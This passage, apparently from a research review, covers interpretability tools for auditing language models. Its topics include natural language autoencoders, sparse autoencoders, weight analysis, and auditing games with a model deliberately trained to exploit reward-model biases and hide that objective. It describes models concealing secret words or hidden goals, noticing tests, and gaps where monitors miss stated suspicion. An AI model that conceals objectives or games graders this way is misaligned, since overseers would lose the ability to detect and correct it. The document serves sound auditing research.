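It is less clear whether the suspicion in the descriptions is the target's or the verbalizer's. The first and third changes alter the text, so a verbalizer that recovered part of the text could recognise a test even if the target hadn't. Some descriptions mention SWE-bench by name, which a copy of Claude could probably identify from the format of the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the verbalizer is less able to draw such conclusions because it receives only one activation.

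The steering results are better evidence because the prompts stay the same. Adding a vector related to testing should make the verbalizer mention tests, so that increase isn't surprising. The drop in mentions after subtracting the vector is more informative, since it suggests that the original descriptions depended on something test-related in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the rates aren't calibrated. A rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time, and using a different number of tokens would change the figure. They recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

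The method can also miss suspicion that the model states openly. In the blackmail test, the model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the NLA method detected that suspicion. The responses were thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. A low detection rate is therefore weak evidence that a model mistook a test for real use.

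### Choosing which tokens to describe

Describing every token would avoid the sampling problem, but the Claude verbalizers generate about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. An alternative is to describe evenly spaced tokens, but *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that Bowkis and Africa found descriptions at such generic positions mostly concerned the format of the nearby text.

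The September 2026 study therefore generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four datasets, using the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for four open models. Two datasets contained prompt injections, instructions placed in a model's input to divert it from its task. A third contained lies, and the fourth came from models with a secret word. A judge decided whether each description was about the relevant threat, not whether it was true.

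In three of the datasets, 1% to 30% of descriptions were about the threat. In one of these, a prompt-injection dataset, descriptions from inside the injected text were 13 to 66 times as likely to be about an injection as descriptions from elsewhere in the same message. In the other prompt-injection dataset, Tensor Trust, the judge counted 68% to 86% of descriptions as being about the threat. That figure means little, because the judge's question could also fit descriptions of a model simply obeying its original instructions.

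The study compared 13 measurements of the model's internal processing as ways to choose tokens, including how uncertain the model was about the next token, how it distributed its attention, and how large its activations were. A much simpler method used only the layout of the conversation, such as whether a token was in the user's message and how far into the message it came. This method ranked the tokens better than the best single measurement in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset.

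When one relevant description per transcript was enough, describing 5% of the tokens, chosen by layout, worked nearly as well as describing all of them. In the first prompt-injection dataset, this method found a relevant description 99.5% as often as describing every token did, compared with 76.1% for random tokens. For the secret words, the figures were 95.8% and 59.4%, respectively. The method did less well on lies, at 81.3%, because relevant descriptions were spread throughout the conversation.

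The layout-based method may do worse in practice because it learned from labelled transcripts in the same dataset, and each dataset put the threat in a fixed part of the conversation. A real attacker could put an instruction anywhere. Requiring three relevant descriptions, which would allow a check for repetition, lowered the figure for secret words from 95.8% to 56.8%.

Someone with only activations wouldn't know the layout unless somebody had stored it with them. They could still use measurements of the activations themselves, which were the best of the 13 in 11 of the 14 combinations. But high values marked relevant tokens in some datasets and irrelevant ones in others, and choosing the wrong direction is worse than picking tokens at random, so they would need labelled examples of the right kind of threat.

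### Secret words in modified models

The same study gives the clearest evidence that an NLA can convey privileged information. It used 12 models with secret words: a "moon", a "ship" and a "snow" version of each of the four open models. The verbalizers had learned only from the original models, but they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, depending on the model.

The word itself appeared in only 3 of 384 transcripts. In the parts of the prompt that were identical for all three versions of a model, the verbalizer named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions and one of the other two words at no more than 2.8%. In some models, the word was readable while the model was still processing the user's question. For example, the verbalizer for Llama 3.3 70B named it at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% in the reply.

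A secret word is probably an easy case. The models had been trained specifically to hint at one concept, so it may be present in far more activations than an ordinary fact, such as the country of one of Li and colleagues' invented people. The researchers also knew which word to look for. An auditor who didn't know it would have to notice that a word such as "moon" kept appearing in descriptions of unrelated text.

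The results suggest that an auditor may not need a new NLA for every modified version of a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw NLAs transfer well between versions of Claude, though they didn't study this carefully. Training a model to conceal something could still make its activations harder to describe in other cases.

### Monitors in production

Developers have become more interested in reading activations because a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

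Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, according to Lindsey, but its interpretability team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The compute they need also limits their use. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered it infeasible to run an NLA on every token while a large model was training, so a monitor would have to describe a small selection of tokens or use a verbalizer that needs less compute. A monitor that read 50 random tokens from a long response, as in the blackmail test, could miss a suspicion that the model had stated openly.

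## A BERT neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

A monitor has to work on texts its makers have never seen, so its readings must mean the same thing on those texts as on the ones used to develop it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily this can fail. Researchers at the time often tried to work out what a neuron does from the inputs that gave it the highest values. This had worked well for image networks, so they tried it on BERT, the encoder that Song and Raghunathan had attacked a year earlier.

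### Three meanings for one neuron

BERT puts a special token at the start of every text. Bolukbasi and colleagues used the final hidden state of that token as the text's embedding and treated each of its 768 numbers as a neuron. They embedded 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

In the Quora questions, the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 asked what a song, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel", means. In the question-answering passages, they began with a date and reported an event, such as a British pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described somebody taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who had only one of these datasets would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

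To find out how common this was, the researchers picked neurons at random and, for each one, collected the ten sentences in a dataset that gave it the highest values. They also made sets of ten random sentences, and sets of the ten sentences furthest along a random direction, which mixes all 768 numbers. Two annotators looked for a property shared by the sentences in each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them.

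| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. This average is probably based on only a few neurons. The counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, which suggests that the 25 are sets of sentences rather than neurons tested on every dataset.

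The result for random directions is more worrying. BERT's design gives them no special role, yet they looked as meaningful as the neurons did. A clear pattern in a direction's top texts is therefore hardly evidence that the model uses that direction.

### Why the patterns appeared

One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues gave is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's embedding space. A linear classifier predicted with high accuracy which dataset a sentence came from, so the top sentences along any direction come from a different region in each dataset. Merging the datasets wouldn't necessarily have shown both patterns. In 62% of the team's comparisons between two datasets, the ten highest values in one didn't overlap with the ten highest in the other, so the top ten of the merged data would all have come from one dataset.

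Another explanation is that sentences with similar meanings have similar embeddings. The sentences that activate a neuron most strongly may therefore come from one cluster and share a meaning, even if the neuron doesn't represent that meaning. In another dataset, they may come from a cluster with a different meaning. The researchers concluded that the patterns came mainly from such clusters. Their measure of clustering was higher for neurons with a pattern than for those without one, but it was low for both (0.026 and 0.010, where 1 is the maximum), so clustering may not be the main cause.

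The last explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another reported 1.6.

BERT does seem to have some directions with a stable meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's value and counted how often each word appeared in each group. In a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.6% of pairs showed the same trend in all four datasets, but this is far more than chance would produce. The words with the most steady trends were mostly common ones such as "can" and "is".

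### Four ways to depend on inputs

Neuron 221 is one of the numbers that BERT computes, so texts were needed only to label it, not to find it. Other decoders depend on inputs in more ways.

| Inputs | What depends on them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Texts used to build the decoder | Which patterns it can find | A CCS probe looks for whatever differs within the pairs it learns from |
| Texts used to name what it finds | What people think a pattern means | Neuron 221 means songs, dated events or pockets |
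| Texts on which people later use it | Whether the name still holds | A truth probe trained on lists of two cities nearly fails on lists of five |
| The model's own training data | What there is to find | Faulty training examples led an early Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English prompts in other languages |

Researchers can choose better texts for building and naming, and can test a decoder on more kinds of text, but they can't change the training data of a finished model. The effects of that data remain in the weights, and they are often what an auditor wants to detect.

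### Sparse autoencoders

A neuron that responds to songs, dates and pockets has no single meaning. Researchers train sparse autoencoders in the hope of finding directions that do. In symbols, the network turns an activation h into a code z and the code into a rebuilt activation ĥ:

z = f(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂z + b₂

In the original type, f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the penalty on the size of z keeps most entries at zero. In the newer TopK type, f keeps only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W₂ is its direction. If z has 2 for a "France" feature, 0.5 for a "question" feature and zeros elsewhere, the rebuilt activation is twice the France direction plus half the question direction, plus the constant b₂.

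Both the features and their names depend on the texts used to produce them, and even a good name can be too broad. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) studied 1,347 features of Gemma 2 2B that had scored well on a standard interpretability test. For each feature, they had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate it, then checked whether the feature responded to them. They found that 82 features responded to at most half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to at most a fifth.

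Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples. They rated 83% of other real examples the same way, so flaws in the new texts don't explain the failures. A feature that people have named "harmful requests" might therefore fail to activate on many harmful requests. Only 6% of the well-scoring features were this unreliable, but the test had excluded almost four fifths of the features originally sampled, including very rare ones.

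### Different features from the same data

To judge how much the training texts matter, we need to know how much the features vary when the texts stay the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They then matched features between two runs. A feature counted as shared if the direction that detects it and the direction that rebuilds it both matched the same feature in the other run, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7.

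Only 30% of features were shared for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, compared with 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in none of the others. Overlap was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training and with the original ReLU type.

Some features that appeared in only one run had precise meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other run responded to word fragments. An auditor who finds no signs of a hidden objective in one dictionary has therefore learned little, since another run might have contained the relevant feature.

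Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, replied that the features that don't reappear matter less than one would expect from their number. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

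The researchers then found that deleting unstable features from the code had little effect on the rebuilt activations or on GPT-2's predictions, while deleting stable ones did much more harm. Unstable features activate less often, so the researchers deleted four times as many of them to make the comparison fair. Descriptions of unstable features tended to be about word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

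They suggest that many unstable features are arbitrary choices of axes. If part of a model's activations spreads evenly over a plane, any two perpendicular directions in it describe that part equally well, so every run finds the plane but picks its own directions. In artificial data with known features, features that shared a plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others almost always did. In GPT-2, the unstable features from different runs also lay in much the same region.

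This reply is convincing for GPT-2, but it doesn't show what the missing 70% in Llama are. The deletion test covered the 10% of features that almost never reappear and left out the 38% between the two groups. A rare surface pattern can also matter to an auditor even if it hardly affects average performance. For example, one unusual string of characters might trigger a hidden instruction.

Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the features were stable, but their descriptions could still score highly. As with the random directions in BERT, a convincing meaning can come from the texts alone.

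### How the training texts change the features

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same definition of a shared feature as Paulo and Belrose. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit to a whole batch of activations.

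| Training activations | Features shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Features shared with the reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Even with 5 million, the rebuilt activations were close in quality to the reference, so two autoencoders can rebuild activations about equally well from almost entirely different features. Paulo and Belrose found little overlap even with identical data, so more data may never remove the disagreement. The figures in the table may also be too high, because the runs seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights had been different.

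Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on random samples with dictionaries trained on samples chosen to be as different from one another as possible. The varied samples contained unusually large activations, with norms 19% to 29% above average in Gemma. Dictionaries trained on the varied samples reconstructed activations less accurately, but their features' descriptions scored better in 79% of comparisons. A researcher could therefore make a dictionary look more interpretable by choosing less typical activations.

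### Features of the activations or of the model

Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a more general objection in the 2025 post *activation space interpretability may be doomed*. They argued that methods for studying one layer's activations in isolation tend to find structure in the activations, which may differ from the structure the model uses to compute.

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, and the point (x, y) always lies on a complicated curve in the available data. The model might process x and y separately, without using this relation. A decoder trained on the model's activations would still learn the curve, even though it is a property of the data rather than of the model's computation. Real texts contain far more such relations than any model can use.

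In their next example, a model might represent blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles by storing colour and shape separately, with later layers using each on its own. A sparse autoencoder would tend to learn four features, one per combination, because its training penalty is lower when one feature is active at a time instead of two, regardless of how the model itself stores the information.

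The problem can also arise inside a computation. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of them. The activations also vary along other directions, which are by-products. Someone with only the activations can't tell which direction is useful, because the next layer's weights determine that.

Readers of the post replied that researchers can change a feature and see whether the output changes as expected, which would expose a relation that the model ignores. They also argued that a person can learn a lot from knowing that a model represents red squares, even if it stores red and square separately. The Apollo researchers answered that the raw neurons also contain everything the model represents, just divided differently, so the whole task is finding the right pieces. They agreed that their argument isn't conclusive and said they had chosen "may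 be" in the title for that reason.

The objection is strongest against a decoder that has only stored activations, because such a decoder can't test a feature by changing it or examine what the next layer uses.

### Reading the weights of a bilinear network

The post suggests using the weights, which contain the whole computation. In principle, this removes the need for texts to build the decoder. The main obstacle is that a feed-forward layer normally applies a curved or bent function to each number, which makes it hard to trace how inputs combine. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid this by building networks with a different kind of layer. It multiplies two weighted sums of the input x, entry by entry:

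g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Any chosen output of this layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which a symmetric matrix Q can describe exactly. Splitting Q into its eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on, gives:

output = xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

For example, the product x₁x₂ equals ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². With x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, this is 4 − 1 = 3. The product consists of one pattern that raises the output and another that lowers it. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a person needs to look at only a few patterns.

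Pearce and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that Stephen Casper set in 2023. An image classifier labeled pictures of handwritten digits "true" or "false", and the task was to work out the rule. The label was "true" if a picture resembled one particular image of a 1 or the same image with black and white swapped. Earlier solvers had combined several methods and needed the dataset and a hint.

Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task because their method doesn't work on the original classifier. They took the difference between its "true" and "false" outputs and computed Q from the weights alone. One eigenvalue was large and positive, and the others were close to zero. Its eigenvector, displayed as an image, showed the hidden 1. The negative of the 1 also counts because the formula contains a square, so a picture that matches either version gives a large positive number.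 Two weaker eigenvectors seemed to reflect overfitting, and they disappeared when the network was trained with stronger safeguards against it.

This recovered hidden information without any inputs, but under favourable conditions. The network had only one bilinear layer, its outputs had known names, and its inputs were pixels that a person can look at. The middle layers of a language model have none of these advantages. When Pearce and colleagues analysed a six-layer language model, they used sparse autoencoders to define a layer's inputs and outputs, so the method again depended on texts. They found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not", though they acknowledge that they picked this example for its clarity.

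### Using the vocabulary to name weights

A language model's vocabulary can also supply names. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) applied the logit lens to weight vectors instead of hidden states and listed the highest-scoring tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, some feed-forward weights gave lists of words related to months, organs or the media, and certain attention heads linked words by gender or geography.

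Dar and colleagues drew their feed-forward examples from favourable cases. Each feed-forward unit has one vector that detects a pattern and another that it adds to the hidden state. The examples were units whose two vectors gave lists of 100 tokens that overlapped by at least 15%, and only about 5% of units met that threshold.

In the test most relevant to an auditor, they trained a smaller GPT-2 to classify film reviews, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and converted the differences into tokens. The resulting lists often contained words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", which reveal what the additional training was about without access to the reviews. This worked for the weights that react to the hidden state but, curiously, not for those that write to it directly. The method also requires the weights from before the additional training, which an outside auditor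 may not have.

Later work has applied the approach to other models. In *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues analysed the attention heads of CLIP's image encoder without data, and could strengthen or suppress particular concepts by editing the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes Weight Oracles, language models trained to read another network's raw weights. They simulated small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, with ordinary code doing part of the calculation.

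### Splitting weights into parts still takes data

Parameter decomposition tries to split a model's weights into simple mechanisms. The reasoning, as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains it, is that training writes the mechanisms into the weights, so that is the natural place to look for them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a version called VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of small parts:

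W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far its input points along v and writes that amount along u. Training adjusts the parts so that the model needs only a few of them for any token. It checks that the others are unnecessary by searching for the combination of removals that would do the most damage.

The model ended up with about 10,000 working parts and needed an average of 205 of them per token. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the necessary parts, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. They also searched for the most damaging removals. Those found in 20 steps changed the predictions moderately, but those found in 160 steps ruined them, so some parts that VPD marks as unnecessary still matter in combination.

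VPD still depends on inputs, because whether a part is necessary depends on the text the model is processing, and researchers name the parts by looking at texts for which they are necessary. Work on single weights also depends on inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed weights one at a time and recorded which inputs this affected. They looked across the whole training distribution because earlier work had found components that do different things on different kinds of text. In models trained to have few nonzero weights, 12% to 31% of the weights had a short description that also held on new text.

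Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that the weights alone can't determine the right way to split them into parts. For example, a matrix that copies a two-dimensional input unchanged is the sum of two parts, one for each axis, but any other pair of perpendicular axes gives the same sum. Gerasimov and colleagues found this ambiguity in activations. Cao and colleagues resolve it by training a sparse autoencoder while splitting the weights, and tying each part to one of the autoencoder's features.

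To compare the methods, they gave a language model four texts that use a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% with VPD, which is no better than guessing. The comparison may be unfair to VPD, because they decomposed only one matrix per model and VPD was designed to split a whole model at once. But their method, which reintroduces the activations, also worked on a matrix from the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B.

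A reader of the Apollo post pointed out that the same weights could be safe on one kind of input and dangerous on another, a limit that no decomposition can remove. Even if the weights show exactly how a classifier separates A from B, someone still has to find out what A and B are.

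## Auditing a model with a hidden objective without its training data

Outside auditors rarely see a model's training data. To test whether they can find a hidden objective without it, researchers need a model whose hidden objective they already know. They call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, after biologists' mice and fruit flies. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic built one in 2025 that other researchers have since reused or copied.

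### A model that exploits its graders

Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores responses in place of human raters. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of being helpful. Marks and colleagues deliberately gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 this objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was first trained on texts that included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

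Holding a few biases back from training helps test whether a model pursues high scores or has only learned separate habits. A model with 47 separate habits would have no reason to show the held-back biases, but one that pursues high scores might, because its training text described them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. After training on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring responses, their model also exploited the five biases they had held back.

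Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the original model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed despite a lot of effort. No team had only the weights or only the data, so the game doesn't show which of them explains the three teams' success.

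Auditors can sometimes uncover the objective through conversation alone. Marks told VentureBeat that the model had learned to hide this only when speaking as the assistant, so it sometimes revealed the objective when researchers had it write the user's next message. This method worked in 1.2% of samples, and asking for a third-person explanation of the assistant's odd behaviour worked in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the Llama version after Sheshadri and colleagues trained it to resist questioning, although that training included neither method.

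### Automated auditors and their dictionaries

Human teams can play the auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues replaced them with a language model agent that could chat with the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Agents tended to stick to an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so both rates may be higher than it would achieve on a new model.

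The most useful tools were a search engine for the training data and the interpretability tools, which included a sparse autoencoder. But the autoencoder helped only if its training texts included the invented documents, and the agents failed when they used one trained on other texts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the successful autoencoder may have worked as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. An auditor without those documents couldn't have trained that autoencoder.

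The Llama version suggests a slightly different explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues used a ready-made sparse autoencoder that had never processed the invented documents, and still found a feature linked to the objective. It was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places or recommended a film, and also when the model read about the Oxford study. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text. An auditor relying on ordinary examples would probably have labelled it "technical content" and not investigated it further. Sheshadri and colleagues found it by using prompts from the model's own training and looking for biases they already knew about, and they aren't sure it would have helped anyone else.

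A sparse autoencoder does much better when the auditor already has examples of the suspicious behaviour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) tested this with planted objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The researchers subtracted from each activation the part that a dictionary of reference features could rebuild, and trained a new autoencoder on the remainder. They then ranked the new autoencoder's features by how much more active they were in transcripts that showed the objective than in control transcripts, and the feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. This works well for describing a behaviour somebody has noticed, but an auditor looking for an unknown objective wouldn't know which transcripts to compare.

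### The 2026 test with generic text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words. They trained the NLA, and a sparse autoencoder for comparison, on generic text that included none of the invented documents. Both read the same layer, just before the middle of the model.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the earlier game. It could talk to the target model in every run and, depending on the run, could also search training data, inspect sparse autoencoder features or read NLA descriptions. It then submitted a report on the root cause of the target's odd behaviours and on as many of those behaviours as it could find.

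Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. A report won only if it established that the target knew about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Naming the Oxford study or finding the invented documents counted, but noticing that the target put chocolate in everything did not. The researchers thought the older grading rules gave too little credit to reports based on evidence from the target's internals, so they extended the rules to accept that evidence. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the grader's results matched theirs, then applied the final version to every run. The change seems fair, but it matters for the comparison because an NLA can produce a sentence containing "known reward model biases", while a sparse autoencoder can only show a feature that somebody has to interpret.

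The table combines the success rate given in The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* with the results that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe.

| Training data the agent could search | No activation tools | Sparse autoencoder | NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Almost never succeeded | Almost never succeeded | Succeeded in 12% of runs |
| All stages of training | Did worse than with the first stage alone | No reliable improvement | Succeeded more often than without it |
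| Only the first stage, which included the invented documents | Did well | No reliable improvement | No improvement |

In a typical success without training data, the agent asked for a recipe, saw chocolate in it, and read descriptions of activations from across the response. Some described the behaviour as an example of known reward-model bias, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA mainly helped agents explain biases they had already noticed, and didn't help them find many more.

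Agents did worse with the complete training data than with the first stage alone. They seem to have assumed that bad behaviour comes from the later stages, so they searched mostly there. With only the first stage, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately. In that setting, the NLA was mostly a distraction.

The 12% success rate is low, and it can't be compared with the 13% from 2025 because the auditor, its software and the grading rules had all changed. If runs were independent, 20 of them would include at least one success 92% of the time (1 − 0.88²⁰), but a real auditor would also have to tell the right report from about 18 wrong ones. The rate also doesn't measure how often the same agents would falsely accuse an ordinary model of having a hidden objective.

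The result also depended on the layer. The text from an NLA for a later layer, two thirds of the way through the model, mentioned particular biases but never reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had chosen the earlier layer because previous researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias there in the same model. An auditor with an unfamiliar model would have to try several layers and train a new NLA for each.

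Training for longer doesn't reliably help. Mentions of reward models generally became more common as the NLA trained, but they also spiked about halfway through, and the researchers don't know why. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing reported results from three other auditing tasks, including one on whether an NLA can reveal that a model silently made something up. NLAs improved on all the tasks early in training, but extended training sometimes made them worse. Letting an NLA use several layers and positions at once improved the results, and might also make the choice of layer matter less.

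### What the auditors still had

In this test, "without training data" means only that the agents couldn't search the invented documents and that the NLA never trained on them directly. But both halves of the NLA started as copies of the audited model, which had trained on the documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these starting weights contained implicit knowledge of the documents, and they interpret the result as NLA training drawing out that knowledge.

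This makes it hard to tell where the words "reward model bias" came from. The activation may have contained the idea, or it may have contained only "chocolate in a recipe" and the verbalizer, which had learned from the same documents, added the rest. Li and colleagues found the same problem when a verbalizer inferred "Pakistan" from the name Mohammad Aziz.

The difference between layers is some evidence that the activation mattered. Both NLAs presumably started from the same audited model, and the one for the later layer mentioned individual biases. If decoding a bias were enough to trigger what a verbalizer had learned about the Oxford study, that NLA should have mentioned reward models too. But this is only one comparison between two separately trained NLAs. A stronger test would use a verbalizer that started from the ordinary Haiku 3.5, which had not been trained on text about the study.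 The secret-word experiments did something similar, and verbalizers made for the original models still named words like "moon". It is unknown whether that would work for something as specific as a catalogue of invented biases.

The source of the phrase may hardly matter to a developer auditing its own model, because the phrase came from the audited model's weights either way and gives the auditor something to investigate. The source matters more for the claim that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe, because a verbalizer's own memory of the documents would not be evidence of that.

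Besides seeing activations, the agents chose the prompts, read the replies and knew which token each activation came from. The researchers also had the model's complete weights, which they needed to make the NLA. Someone who had only a file of activations would find the model much harder to audit.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Another way to do without the training data is to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both versions on the same text and subtract one hidden state from the other:

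δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They average δ over 10,000 unrelated web texts, separately for each of the first five token positions. Changes that depend on a particular text should mostly cancel, leaving any shift that fine-tuning added regardless of the text. To interpret this average, they convert it into a list of likely tokens using the logit lens and a version of Patchscopes. They also add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests.

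One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. The token list for its average difference included "Culinary". When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model began to write about a cake-baking method. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training on only lists of numbers, and its token list included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

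To avoid relying on their own impressions, Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the answer had roughly the right topic, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
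|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The topic of the fine-tuning data was easy to find, but the details usually weren't. The auditor needed both versions of the model, or at least activations from both on the same texts and a way to turn the differences into words. The auditor didn't need the fine-tuning data or a prompt related to it.

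Minder and colleagues think the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about cake, the model can improve its predictions by representing "cake" all the time. When they replaced the part of each activation along δ with its original value, three models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of them got better at predicting unrelated text.

If this explanation is right, broader training should leave weaker traces, and it did. Even one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts made the topic much harder to read. With equal amounts of both, no agent averaged above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no detectable trace. The method therefore works best on narrowly fine-tuned models, the kind researchers make for tests.

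### The same behaviour, made in different ways

A test model might also be easy to read because it shows its planted behaviour strongly. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They made 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to detect the quirks with activation oracles, the logit lens and two other techniques.

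Quirks varied widely in how easy they were to detect, depending on the training method, the type of model and even how the training texts were generated. No training method consistently produced the easiest quirks to detect, but one usually produced some of the hardest to detect with activation oracles and with steering. This method changed some of the data in a stage of the model's original training, so the model learned the quirk along with everything else instead of having it added afterwards. This is probably closer to how an unwanted behaviour would arise in a real model.

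Distillation, in which a new model learns from another model's responses, also made quirks harder to read. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% in their students. The rate was lowest, at 5.6%, for students of models trained on preference pairs. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that direct training leaves traces of the training texts' artificial style. A student learns from more natural responses and may pick up the quirk without that style.

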